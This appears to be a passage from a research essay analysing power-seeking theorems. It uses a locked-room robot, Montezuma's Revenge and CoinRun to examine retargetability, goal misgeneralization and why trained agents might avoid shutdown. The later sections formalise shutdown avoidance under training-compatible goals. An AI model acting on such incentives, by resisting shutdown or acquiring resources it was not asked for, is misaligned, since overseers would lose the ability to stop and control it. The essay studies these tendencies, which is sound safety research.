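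When the goal is a picture, shuffling the pixels produces noise that doesn't match any place. Swapping whole photographs works better, but then the number of goals for each place depends on how many photographs the engineer takes there. If the engineer takes 900 photographs in the first room and 100 behind the door, most of the commands are for the first room, even though 30 of the 40 cells are behind the door.

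The theorem already covers rules that take a number as their goal, so we can apply it to any finite list of sentences by numbering them and shuffling the numbers. Every shuffle gives an allowed command. But the theorem is then no more informative than a count of the commands on the list, and that count depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the delivery robot understands "switch off", "shut down", "power down" and "go to sleep", plus one sentence for each of the three rooms. Four of its seven commands now require it to switch off, compared with one in four when each resting place had a single command.

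Swapping words inside a sentence is more informative when it works. Replacing "lab" with "store" in "Take the parcel to the lab" gives another sensible request. But "switch off" has no noun to replace, and many swaps produce nonsense. For open-ended language, it is safer to group sentences by the outcome they ask for and state how we formed the groups.

### Goals built from features

Designers rarely let a goal assign a separate value to every state. A more practical goal is a short list of weights on features, such as the number of items of each type that the agent holds at the end. Permuting the goal then means swapping weights between features, which allows far fewer permutations than swapping values between states.

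Turner and Tadepalli analyse goals of this kind in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player gets a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet on the final screen, so the goal consists of four weights. An orbit of these goals has at most 24 members, however many screens the game can display.

Turner and Tadepalli consider a learning algorithm that can explore the first room and three others. A player that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with a key. A player that leaves can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Every item has a different positive weight. They argue that if training produces a player that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, and that swapping the two weights would produce a player that leaves to get the sword.

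A perfect player would leave under any positive weights, even without the swap, because it can finish with both items. Its tendency to leave depends more on the restriction to positive weights than on the swap. If every item has a negative weight, the best result is to finish with nothing, which the player can do without leaving. Any permutation of four negative weights is still four negative weights, so the player has no reason to leave under any member of the orbit.

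Some features don't have the required symmetry. Suppose a robot can end up one metre west, east or north of its starting point, and the east and north places are behind a door. Each command gives one weight to distance east and another to distance north. If both weights are −1, the western place has a reward of 1 and the other two have −1. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so this orbit has only one member, and it favours the western place, the only one on the near side of the door. Turner and Tadepalli's definition requires the larger set to be favoured in every orbit, so this example doesn't satisfy it.

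Features can also make a tendency stronger. Suppose the delivery robot can end in one of its three rooms, in sleep mode or in full shutdown. If goals assign separate values to all five endings, there are three rooms and two ways of being off, and the retargeting factor is 1. If goals treat sleep and full shutdown alike, there is only one way of being off, and the factor rises to 3. If goals distinguish only "on" from "off", there is one of each and the tendency disappears. The environment is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't determine the strength of the tendency by itself.

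### When some goals are more frequent

The theorem gives every command one vote, but a small change to its proof allows for unequal frequencies. Let w(g) be the share of episodes in which the operator gives goal g. Let P(A) be the total share of goals that favour A, and P(B) the total share of goals that favour B. Suppose the policy is retargetable from A to B with factor n, and each permuted goal φᵢ·g comes up at least c times as often as the original goal g. Then

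P(B) ≥ n × c × P(A)

To prove this, take any goal g that favours A. Its n permuted versions all favour B, and each has a frequency of at least c × w(g), so together they contribute at least n × c × w(g) to P(B). No two goals that favour A share a permuted version, so we can add these contributions over all such goals without counting anything twice. P(B) is therefore at least n × c × P(A).

Now suppose the command names one of the ten cells on the near side of the locked room's door in 90% of episodes and one of the 30 cells behind it in the other 10%, with cells on the same side equally likely. Each near cell is then named in 9% of episodes and each far cell in a third of 1%, so c is 1/27. With n = 3, P(B) is at least 3 × 1/27 × 0.9, which is 10%. A competent robot takes the key in exactly 10% of episodes, although it would still take it for 75% of the commands on the list.

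The two rooms are equally likely when c is 1/3, that is, when operators name each near cell three times as often as each far cell. In general, a retargeting factor of n can outweigh a preference of up to n to one for the goals that favour A.

A single c can be too pessimistic, because one unpopular goal may bring it down to zero. We can instead give each permutation its own value:

P(B) ≥ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) × P(A)

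For example, suppose operators never ask for cell 40 but name the other 39 equally often. The third permutation sends cell 10 to cell 40, so c₃ is 0, while c₁ and c₂ are still 1. At least two-thirds of episodes therefore have goals behind the door. The exact share is 29 out of 39, or about 74%.

P(A) and P(B) are the shares of goals for which the agent is more likely to end in A or in B, and these can differ from how often it ends in each set. A policy that ends in B 51% of the time whatever its goal, and in A otherwise, has a P(B) of 100% but still ends in A 49% of the time. For the competent robot, the share of goals and the share of episodes agree because each command determines which room it ends up in.

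Frequencies can cancel even a very large retargeting factor. Suppose operators prefer short commands, so that every extra bit of length halves a command's frequency. Suppose also that a permuted goal can only be expressed as the original goal plus a label identifying the swap. Labels for 500 swaps need nine bits each, so c is 1/512 and n × c is about 0.98. The guaranteed majority is 500 to one if all goals are weighted equally, but it disappears once they are weighted by frequency. More swaps don't help, because they need longer labels. In practice, a permuted goal often has a short name ("cell 14" is barely longer than "cell 4"), so the true share may be much higher than this guarantee.

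### Randomly drawn desires

To study random desires, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. He draws these numbers at random, with the same expected value for every outcome. Each number is equally likely to fall above or below that value and is independent of the numbers for other outcomes.

If Sia faces a single decision, she is then just as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. With three or more acts, however, some may be more likely than others to be best. Suppose her desires follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of an act certain to lead to one outcome varies as much as a single desire. An act that leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability averages two desires, so its expected utility has only about 71% of that spread. Among three such acts, one with a wider spread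 is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

This produces Gallow's bias towards acts that leave less to chance, but the bias can be small. In his illustration, three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen. He also proves that every act has a minimum chance of being chosen, which is one in eight when there are four acts. He doubts that this bias favours the usual convergent goals, because an agent that improves its own mind may find its later choices harder to predict. He would not give better than even odds that Sia makes choices that promote her survival or acquire resources.

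His even odds for any pair of acts are consistent with the count of 30 in 40. The locked room can be treated as a choice among 40 plans, one for each cell. The plans for cell 4 and cell 25 are each best under one command, so neither is best more often than the other. But 30 of the 40 plans begin by fetching the key.

Gallow has an example with the same structure. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Only one of her plans is to take the first prize, and all the others start with waiting, so he calls her "incredibly likely to wait". If there are 100 prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, she has a 99% chance of waiting on the first day. Random desires can therefore make a first move nearly certain, rather than just slightly more likely, when it leads to far more plans than the alternative.

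In an online exchange about his paper, Gallow accepted that Sia has some bias towards power-seeking plans simply because there are more of them. He described this as one of two competing biases, and said he was not at all confident about what she would do in the case under discussion. One reason for caution, given in his paper, is that a plan to gain power may leave a lot to chance.

He also shows that having more choices later is different from staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she commits to a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. This is a good objection to counting plans without considering their goal. If an operator's command is "stay alive", a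 competent agent takes the safe option, however many plans begin with roulette.

The main difference between Sia and a goal-conditioned agent is what their goals can refer to. Gallow thinks outcomes should record which act Sia chose, because a real agent may care about that. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to stop calculating to disempower humanity. Designers who only let commands name a cell rule out most of the desires that Sia might have. Such a command can't express a dislike of fetching keys. It also gives the same value to every route that ends in that cell, which violates Gallow's third condition, that the values of different histories be independent.

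Tarsney's reply to Gallow doesn't assume independence, and his interiority result still holds for almost every random agent. This is consistent with the even odds between single acts, because he compares situations that each offer a range of plans.

Clark's argument doesn't rely on random goals. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, then shutting it down sooner makes success less likely by definition. This holds for each of the 40 cells in the locked room, except the robot's starting cell if it starts on one of them, however rarely operators ask for that cell. But Clark concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. The argument also doesn't show that the robot has any reason to take a key it doesn't need.

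Gallow ends by calling for more careful empirical work on the desires future AI systems are likely to have. For an agent that takes its goal as an input, part of that work is logging the commands it is given.

### Whether harmless goals are hard to specify

Turner and colleagues concede that designers don't pick goals at random, but argue that harmless ones may be hard to specify. In the locked room, harmless goals are easy to specify, because a tester can run all 40 commands and find the ten that don't require the key.

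The answer is more convincing if the goals also have to be useful. Thorstad disputes the claim that it is hard to find useful goals for which power has no value. In the locked room, how hard it is depends on where people want parcels delivered. If every customer is behind the door, the ten commands that don't involve the key are easy to specify, but nobody wants them. If most customers are in the first room, a designer can offer a good service without involving the key.

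Open-ended language also makes specification harder because nobody can test every sentence in advance, and an operator may not know what a request involves. Someone who asks for cell 25 may never have heard of the key. Careful wording doesn't help someone who doesn't know there is anything to avoid.

People want some of the behaviour the theorems predict. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a map-making robot, whose users would want it to protect itself from being deactivated. A filter that rejects every command requiring self-protection would also reject the command to make maps. Designers need to separate harmful ways of gaining power from harmless ones, which the retargeting factor doesn't do.

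### The operator, the agent or the lock

When the operator says "cell 25" and the robot fetches the key, the command, the robot's policy and the lock are all causes of this power-seeking. The operator didn't ask for the key, but the robot would have left it alone if the command had been "cell 4". It would also have left the key alone if the command had stayed the same but its policy had been to drive in circles.

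We can still ask which change would remove the behaviour and what we would lose by making it. The figures below show the average number of commands for which each of the three robots introduced earlier takes the key, under the original conditions and after two changes.

| Robot | All 40 commands, door locked | Only the 10 first-room commands | All 40 commands, door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key only when the goal needs it | 30 | 0 | 0 |
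| Takes the key on three runs in four, whatever the goal | 30 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always takes the key, then goes to the goal | 40 | 10 | 40 |

Filtering the commands stops the first robot from taking the key, which shows that its behaviour depended on what operators asked for, but operators lose 30 of the 40 commands. Opening the door also stops the robot from taking the key, and it can still carry out all 40. Opening the door is the better test and remedy, unless the lock was there to keep the robot out.

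The other two robots keep taking the key after either change, so their behaviour comes at least partly from the policy. This doesn't prove that they value keys for their own sake. A robot that trained only with a locked door may not have learned that it doesn't need the key when the door is open.

Changing the policy can stop all three robots from taking the key, but a broad change is less informative about why they took it. If designers penalize taking the key heavily enough, and training succeeds, every robot leaves it, whatever its earlier reason for taking it. Because the door is locked, every robot then also fails at 30 commands. A penalty that applies only when the goal is in the first room is more informative. The first robot still takes the key for 30 commands, while the third now takes it for 30 instead of 40. No command required the key in those ten extra cases, so they came from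 the third robot's policy.

This division matters for deciding who should act. An operator can avoid commands that need the key only if told which ones they are. Designers can train the robot not to take the key unnecessarily, but they can't remove the necessary kind of key-taking without making the robot less useful or changing the building. If the key gives access to something dangerous, designers are still responsible even though the operator picked the cell, because they put that cell in the goal space.

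### Ambitious and modest commands

The theorems can't establish whether real operators mostly ask for things in the first room or behind the door. Everyday errands are a reason to expect modest commands, since a person who wants a parcel moved across a room gains nothing from asking for more.

But the goals that operators request may change as agents improve. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning algorithms are often impressive because people can retarget them towards many different outcomes. Their example is Go-Explore, which is probably good at exploring even when rewards are rare. It can discover more combinations of items in *Montezuma's Revenge* than a weaker explorer, so changing the weights can redirect it to more places. Similarly, operators have little reason to name cells that a robot can't reach. Once a better robot can unlock the door, they may start asking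 for the cells behind it, and an estimate based on the old robot's command log would be too low for how often the new one takes the key.

Giving the robot mostly modest commands may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose 10% of commands require the key and each command is independent of the others. The chance that at least one command requires the key is about 65% over the next 10 commands and about 90% over the next 22. This hardly matters if the robot hangs the key up again after each episode. If it keeps the key, the share of ambitious commands mainly determines how soon it first receives one, and it will already have the key for every command after that.

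## Policies that follow their goal imperfectly

Suppose the locked-room robot learns the route to every cell except cell 34, and stays in the first room when the operator names that cell. It now goes through the door for 29 commands and stays in the first room for 11. Its behaviour has hardly changed, but the theorem now guarantees a retargeting factor of only 2 instead of 3, because a factor of 3 would require 33 commands that send the robot through the door.

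The theorem requires every swap to flip the choice, and a trained network can fail to meet this requirement in several ways:

| Failure | Example in the locked room | Commands that lead through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals share a code | The encoder keeps only the last digit, so cells 4, 14, 24 and 34 give the policy the same input | Anywhere from 0 to 40, depending on training |
| The policy treats rare goals as common ones | Cells 31 to 40 hardly appeared in training, and the robot goes to cells 1 to 10 instead | 20 |
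| The policy never reaches distant goals | The robot never learned to use the key | 0 |
| The policy falls back on a habit | The robot learned from recordings in which the key and the door always came first | 40 |

Since these failures push in different directions, we can't assume that a less competent robot takes the key less often.

### Goals that share a code

A policy can't distinguish two goals that have the same code. If the encoder keeps only the last digit of the cell number, each code stands for one cell in the first room and three behind the door. A robot that imitates the most common first move for each code will head for the key under all 40 commands. But suppose the robot learns from rewards, loses a little reward for each step, and has to settle in one cell. Each of the four cells has a one-in-four chance of being the goal, so the robot goes to the nearest one, which is in the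 first room, and never takes the key.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a number line to show that an encoder can lose this information even if it keeps everything needed to estimate values. An agent moves one step left or right at a time and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal. The optimal value depends only on the distance to the goal, so a code that records only the distance is enough to estimate value perfectly. But goals one step to the left and one step to the right have the same code, even though they require opposite moves.

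Hyeon and colleagues split a policy's expected error into two parts:

expected error = modelling error + I(A; G | S, Z)

Here A is the best action, G the goal, S the state and Z the code. The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the goal adds about the best action when we already know the state and the code. More training can reduce the modelling error, but it can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. In the locked room, knowing the goal gives about 0.81 bits of information about whether to fetch the key, and the last-digit code discards all of it.

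Another experiment tested trained networks on simulated block-moving tasks. A planner with access to an optimal route gave each policy a series of nearby subgoals, so poor planning couldn't explain a failure. Policies whose goal code came from value training succeeded much less often than policies that learned the code along with their actions. The value estimates were reliable and rose along the route as they should.

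Researchers disagree about how much the quality of the code matters. *DAGR* (2026) claims that the code's quality determines whether a policy generalises to unseen pairs of states and goals. According to *Dual Goal Representations* (2025), an ideal code keeps enough information to choose the best action and discards everything irrelevant to reaching the goal, which should help with unfamiliar goals.

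Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this idea in simulated mazes. They replaced the learned code with exact shortest-path distances from a set of landmarks to the goal. They found no clear difference in six of nine comparisons, while the exact code did better in two and the learned code did better in one. They then added noise until the code ranked distant goals roughly in reverse order. Success fell by about five or six percentage points, a drop they couldn't distinguish from chance. By contrast, giving the policy extra features of its own position raised success in one large maze from 32% to 84%.

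These results are compatible with the number-line example. Sakib and colleagues drew the noise once and kept it fixed, so goals in different places could still have different codes. A network can probably learn what to do with an inaccurate code as long as goals that need different actions remain distinguishable. This explanation only covers goals that resemble the training goals, because an arbitrary code for an unfamiliar goal wouldn't indicate whether the goal is behind the door. Results from maze navigation alone also can't show how other kinds of agents would handle inaccurate codes.

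### Falling back on habit

Even a distinct code doesn't help if it has no effect on what the policy does. Some of the clearest examples are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that these models often repeat well-learned behaviours and pick objects they saw frequently in training, whatever the instruction.

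An ordinary success rate can hide this problem. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained on images without the instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for a model that received the instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the task could usually be inferred from the image. *CAST* (2025) found that a standard model navigated well but largely ignored language. It could still succeed at "move between the rows of chairs" just by avoiding collisions. Adding counterfactual labels to the training data made the model follow instructions better and doubled its success in a manipulation test with distracting objects.

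Training on distant goals can also teach a policy to ignore its goal, because hindsight relabelling sets the goal to wherever the robot ended up. If the robot took one step east, the goal identifies the action exactly, but if it wandered for 50 steps, its final cell is only weak evidence of which way it first turned. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, give the example of moving three objects. Up to six orders of moving them lead to the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first.

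They prove a bound on how far a certain kind of trained policy can depart from habit, which here means the average behaviour in the training data when we disregard the goal:

average of D² ≤ average of Δ²/(8α²) + I(A; G | S)

D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy and the habit give to any set of actions. Δ is the gap in estimated value between the best and worst actions, and a higher temperature α makes the policy respond less to this gap. I(A; G | S) measures how much the relabelled goal reveals about the recorded action. For example, if Δ is always 0.2α and I(A; G | S) is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.015. The policy then differs from the habit by at most about 12 percentage points on average, whatever the operators ask for.

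Both terms tend to shrink as goals get further away, because one step makes little difference to the value of a distant goal. A small right-hand side means the policy must stay close to habit, but a large one doesn't guarantee that the policy follows its goal.

To check whether this affects easy goals too, Zhou and colleagues trained policies on goals at various distances, then gave them nearby subgoals from a perfect planner. Policies that only imitated recorded actions became much worse at reaching nearby goals after training on distant ones. Reinforcement learning reduced this decline, as did some training mixtures that still contained many nearby goals. Policies trained on more distant goals also chose actions that were less sensitive to small changes in the goal, relative to changes in the current state, even when the goal was close.

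A second policy, trained only on nearby goals, partly fixed the problem. The main policy learned to copy how the second one responded to changes in the state, which also made it more sensitive to goals. Its success rate at moving three blocks rose from 4% to 30%.

The locked-room robot's habit depends on the recordings. If they mostly show robots staying in the first room, falling back on habit will make the robot take the key less often. If they mostly show robots fetching the key, the robot will take it even when its goal is cell 4.

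### How many errors a majority can absorb

Exact retargetability fails after one mistake, but the majority it predicts is sturdier. Suppose an ideal policy ends in A for a goals and in B for n times as many, which is na goals. A learned policy follows the first group correctly but wrongly ends in A for a share e of the second. It now ends in B for (1 − e)na goals and in A for a + ena. Dividing one by the other gives

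B-goals per A-goal ≥ (1 − e)n / (1 + en)

This is a lower bound because the policy may also go to B by mistake for some goals that belong to A, which would raise the ratio.

B keeps its majority as long as (1 − e)n is greater than 1 + en, or equivalently

e < (n − 1)/(2n)

| Retargeting factor n of the ideal policy | B keeps its majority if e is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (there is no majority to lose) |
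| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 40 | 48.75% |
| Very large | Almost 50% |

In the locked room, n is 3. If the robot fails on a fifth of the 30 far goals by staying in the first room, it goes through the door for 24 commands and stays for 16. If it fails on a third, it goes through for 20 and stays for 20. Even with an enormous retargeting factor, the majority is lost if the policy fails on more than half of the B-goals, because nearly all the goals are B-goals when the factor is that large.

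The bound assumes that a failed attempt ends in A. If the robot gets stuck in the doorway instead, and we count the doorway as neither A nor B, the ratio is (1 − e)n. In the locked room, the majority then holds as long as e is below two-thirds.

This matters most for shutdown. If A contains only Off, a robot that gets lost on the way to cell 25 fails to get the key but is still running, so it hasn't ended in A. An error-prone policy can therefore lose its tendency to gather resources long before it loses its tendency to avoid switching off, unless its errors include pressing the switch.

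### Errors fall on the longer plans

Goals that require resources usually need longer plans, which offer more chances to fail. Errors are therefore probably not spread evenly over all 40 commands, and a robot that makes few errors overall may not have a low e.

Suppose the robot takes 5 steps to reach a cell in the first room and 25 to fetch the key and reach a cell behind the door. Suppose also that each step succeeds independently, and that one failed step leaves the robot in the first room. With 98% reliability per step, it succeeds on about 90% of runs with near goals but only 60% with far goals. If e is measured over runs instead of goals, it is about 40%, above the limit of one-third, and the robot goes through the door on only 45% of runs. It needs about 98.4% reliability per step to go through the door on a majority of runs, and at 99.9% it does so on 73%.

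Real steps aren't independent, and a good policy can recover from mistakes, but the benchmark results of Zhou and colleagues show a similar decline. One earlier method succeeded 72% of the time when its robot arm had to handle one block, 40% with two, 4% with three and never with four. Their repair raised these rates to 86%, 57%, 30% and 3%. We can't convert these figures into an error rate per step, because more blocks also make a task harder for reasons other than its length.

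A habit of taking the key has the opposite effect, and the two kinds of error can cancel out. If a robot fails to fetch the key for 5 of the 30 far goals and takes it unnecessarily for 5 of the 10 near ones, it takes the key for 30 commands in total. This matches the prediction for a perfectly competent robot, even though this robot chooses wrongly for a quarter of its commands.

### Retargeting the player of *Montezuma's Revenge*

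In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player needs a key to leave the first room, and rewards are so rare that many algorithms never find any. DQN never leaves that room, according to Turner and Tadepalli, so it is an extreme case of failure on long plans.

Turner and Tadepalli relied on a 2015 paper for this rather than testing it themselves. In that paper, basic DQN scored zero, which meant that it had never picked up the first key. An algorithm that never picks up an item gets zero reward however much the items are worth. Its training data, and therefore its behaviour, are the same for every choice of weights, including when the weights of the key and the sword are swapped.

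Go-Explore, an algorithm published in 2021 that remembers promising places and returns to them, had only recently solved the game. The contrast with DQN led Turner and Tadepalli to expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. Their claims have very different kinds of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A player that maximises the reward for its final items tends to leave the first room, with factor 3 | A proof for positive weights: staying offers only a key, while leaving offers a sword, a torch or an amulet |
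| A simple learner choosing among five first moves is retargetable from one move to the other four, with factor 4 | A proof for a learner with 100 trials, which almost always finds the best move |
| DQN can't be retargeted out of the first room | An inference from the published score of zero |
| Go-Explore is highly retargetable | A judgement that it is "probably good" at exploring for such rewards |
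| More impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and sufficiently advanced ones will train agents that seek power in the real world | Speculation |

The inference about better algorithms is plausible, partly because it is nearly true by definition. An algorithm that can reach more outcomes gives its users more outcomes to choose from. In the locked room, as the robot gets better at long plans, e falls from 1 to 0 and the share of commands that lead through the door rises from 0% to 75%. Better planning can't raise the share above 75%, so if a tester measures 90%, the extra 15 points must come from something else, such as a habit.

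But results from one game and two algorithms can't establish a general trend. The work of Zhou and colleagues also indicates that training a policy to reach more distant goals can make it less responsive to all its goals, so an agent can gain a larger range of possible destinations in principle while becoming harder to direct to any of them.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that a learning process will show the tendency after a finite amount of training if the policy it is approaching does. This is true for the locked room, because there are only 40 goals and the ideal policy has a clear choice between the rooms for each, so a policy close enough to the ideal will favour the same room every time. Ties can prevent this. Suppose the ideal policy is equally likely to end in A or B under every goal, while the learning policy always favours A by a margin that shrinks towards zero. The ideal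 policy satisfies the theorem's conclusion trivially, because no goal favours A, but the learning policy violates it at every stage. The "rather mild conditions" that Turner and Tadepalli expect to need would have to rule out such cases.

### Counting how strongly a policy chooses

Counting goals while ignoring the size of each preference is especially misleading when the policy is unreliable. Suppose the robot follows every near goal correctly but fails on 40% of its attempts at each far goal by staying in the first room. For each of the 30 far goals, it is still more likely to go through the door than to stay, so the theorem's count remains 30 to 10. But if the operator gives each command once, the robot goes through the door on an average of 18 of the 40 runs and stays in the first room on 22.

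In an online discussion of the theorem, a reader proposed a stricter condition called scalar-retargetability. It requires a single permutation φ such that, whenever a goal favours A by a margin of c, the permuted goal favours B by at least c:

if f(A | g) − f(B | g) = c > 0, then f(B | φ·g) − f(A | φ·g) ≥ c

The unreliable robot fails this condition. When its goal is cell 4, it always stays in the first room, so it favours that room by a margin of 1. Any permutation has to turn cell 4 into a far goal, which the robot favours by only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

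When the condition holds, we can compare total margins instead of counting goals. Each goal that favours A has its own permuted partner that favours B by at least as much, so the margins for B, summed over the orbit, are at least as large as those for A. If every goal is equally frequent, the policy therefore ends in B at least as often as in A.

Totals also avoid the cycles that majority counts allow. In the earlier example, options X, Y and Z each have the scores 1, 2 and 3 in a different order, so each totals 6 and all three tie. When every score is 0 or 1, as for a competent robot in a deterministic world, the totals and the majority count always favour the same side.

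The proposal needs more care when the retargeting factor is above 1. Suppose one goal gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and two permuted goals reverse these numbers. The margin is 0.2 each time, and twice as many goals favour B. Averaged over the three goals, though, the policy ends in B only about 53% of the time, not two-thirds, because the probabilities sum to 1.6 for B and 1.4 for A. In general, n suitable permutations make the sum of the margins for B at least n times the sum for A, but they don't guarantee that B is n times as frequent as A.

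### A goal-swap test

A tester who can run the policy doesn't have to prove that it is retargetable. The following test measures how far it is from the ideal:

1. Build sets of goals by swapping outcomes. In the locked room, cells 4, 14, 24 and 34 form one of ten sets, each with one near goal and three far ones.
2. Run the policy many times on each goal from the same starting state. Record whether it reached the goal, which room it ended in and whether it took the key.
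3. For each set, count the runs that ended in A and in B, and note which swaps changed the more frequent choice.
4. Repeat the runs with scrambled goals. Give the policy a command drawn at random from the same list, but file the result under the original goal.

Scrambling doesn't change the expected total if all commands are equally frequent. A competent robot still goes through the door on 75% of runs, because 75% of the random commands name a cell behind it. But scrambling changes how the result depends on the original goal. With the true commands, the robot goes through the door on every run whose original goal is far and on none whose original goal is near. With scrambled commands, both figures are about 75%. If a policy ignores its goal, scrambling changes neither figure.

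Scrambled goals are a better control than noise, since a network may behave strangely on unfamiliar input. They also show why a success rate isn't enough. The image-only model in *LangForce* would pass a test in which each scene has an obvious task, but it can't respond when only the instruction changes.

*When Vision Overrides Language* introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that already does much of this for robot models. It gives them alternative instructions that are feasible in the same scene, which the models often failed to follow. The paper also proposes a remedy that strengthens the instruction's influence while the robot is running. This improved one leading model's language-following score by 9.7% without extra training and by 15.5% with a separate image-only model. To test for power-seeking, such a benchmark would have to include some alternative instructions that need a resource and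 some that don't.

The test gives three results that should be read together. The failure rate on far goals estimates e, the rate of key-taking on near goals shows how often the robot takes the key unnecessarily, and the overall count shows how often an operator who uses every command equally will see it take the key. A low overall count is reassuring only if the robot also succeeds at the far goals by some other means. If it fails at them, more training may teach it to fetch the key.

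The tester can also keep some goals out of training. For example, the robot might train on cells 1 to 30 and be tested on a range that includes cells 31 to 40. Comparing those ten with the other far cells shows whether the robot treats new commands the same way as familiar ones. Every set contains an untrained cell, so a failure to generalise would appear as a third swap that doesn't flip the choice.

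## What training leaves undetermined, and what follows for shutdown

If a robot trains on cells 1 to 30, many different rules for handling "cell 34" fit everything it did in training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar study a version of this problem in which the agent learns a single goal. They ask whether most of the goals it might have learned would lead it to avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation.

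### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar divide the environment into states the agent visited in training and states it didn't. A reward function belongs to the training-compatible goal set if it makes the trained agent's action the best one in every visited state. They assume that the agent learns some member of this set, which may not be the reward function its trainers used.

Their example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the character starts at the far left, a coin lies at the far right, and the coin is the only source of reward. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same moves in every training level, so both goals are in the compatible set.

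To separate the goal of getting the coin from that of reaching the end of the level, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin at the end and tested them with it in random places (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents often missed the coin and ran to the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. An agent that picked at random among three rightward moves did only 3.63 percentage points worse, because moving right often leads to the coin.

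### Swapping the reward for shutdown

In Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting, the agent is in a state it has never visited. One action always leads to a terminal state, where the agent is off and the run is over. The other actions lead to other unfamiliar states. All rewards are zero or higher, and the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once.

The alternative to shutdown is a recurrent state, meaning one that the agent can keep returning to with certainty, such as a room where it can stay. The proof depends on how much those repeated visits are worth. Suppose the agent follows a policy that reaches the state and keeps returning. Its discounted visit count is

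V = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × 1(the agent is in that state at step t)]

where the sum runs over all steps from t = 1, and 1(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a room d steps away where the agent can stay, V = γᵈ⁻¹/(1 − γ).

Now take a compatible goal under which shutdown is optimal. Let r₀ be its reward for shutdown and r its reward for a recurrent state with V above 1. Shutting down returns γr₀, and going to the recurrent state returns at least γrV. Shutdown is optimal, so r₀ must be at least rV, which makes it larger than r. If we swap the two rewards, the recurrent state returns at least γr₀V, while shutdown returns only γr. Shutdown is no longer optimal. (If r₀ and r are both 0, the swap changes nothing, so the argument needs some positive reward to move.)

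Krakovna and Kramar argue that the swapped goal is still compatible, because both states are new, so the swap doesn't change any reward the agent received in training. Each recurrent state with V above 1 provides one swap, and different swaps put the high reward in different states, so the retargeting factor n is the number of these recurrent states. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, ignoring ties. If training picks a compatible goal uniformly at random, this share is also the probability that the chosen goal avoids shutdown.

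Suppose there are nine rooms where the agent can stay, at distances of 1 to 9 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, V is 10 for the nearest room and about 4.3 for the farthest. All nine qualify, so n is 9 and at least 90% of compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.5, V is 2 for the nearest room, exactly 1 for the next and lower for the rest. Only one room qualifies, so n is 1 and the guaranteed share falls to 50%.

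Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, shutdown has a reward of 12, and each room has a reward of 1. Shutting down returns 10.8 and the nearest room returns 9, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and the farthest room, that room returns about 46.5 and shutdown returns 0.9, so the agent does not shut down.

With a discount factor of 0.5, the same kind of swap can fail to make shutdown the worse option. If shutdown has a reward of 3 and a room three steps away has a reward of 2, their discounted values are 1.5 and 0.5. After the rewards are swapped, shutdown is still worth more, at 1 compared with 0.75 for the room.

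The share that the proof can guarantee drops from 90% to 50%, but the actual share may not change. For example, among goals that give a reward of 1 to one of the ten endings and 0 to everything else, nine out of ten avoid shutdown at either discount factor.

### One mapping for many commands

A goal-conditioned agent needs a different definition, because it may pursue a different objective for each command. The following extension is not in Krakovna and Kramar's paper. A training-compatible goal mapping is a rule that assigns a reward function to every command, such that for every combination of command and state that training covered, the policy's action is optimal under the reward function assigned to that command.

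Training covers combinations of command and state, so a familiar command can still be untested in a new state. Suppose an engineer carries the delivery robot to another building, from which it can't get back to its old lab, and says "lab". If the robot's objective is a reward of 1 in the old lab and 0 everywhere else, then everything it can reach is worth 0, including shutdown. A robot that had learned exactly this objective would be indifferent between shutting down and staying on. The actual robot's behavior will depend on parts of its learned objective that training never tested, such as whether some other room with benches counts as a lab. Krakovna and Kramar permute the rewards that training leaves undetermined, so their theorem carries over most directly to this case.

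A new command can also arrive in a familiar state, as when the robot is at its dock and hears "kitchen" for the first time. Its behaviour in training gives no information about that command, so a compatible mapping may assign it any reward function, even one that concerns only familiar places. The swaps can then use familiar states too. If shutdown gives its reward once and the discount factor is 0.9, each of the three rooms has a V of 9, so the robot avoids shutdown under at least 75% of the possible objectives for "kitchen".

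The definition of a compatible mapping is far too permissive to describe real networks, which use the same weights for every command. It leaves out whatever let the network of Schaul and colleagues reach goals in a fourth room that it had not been trained to reach.

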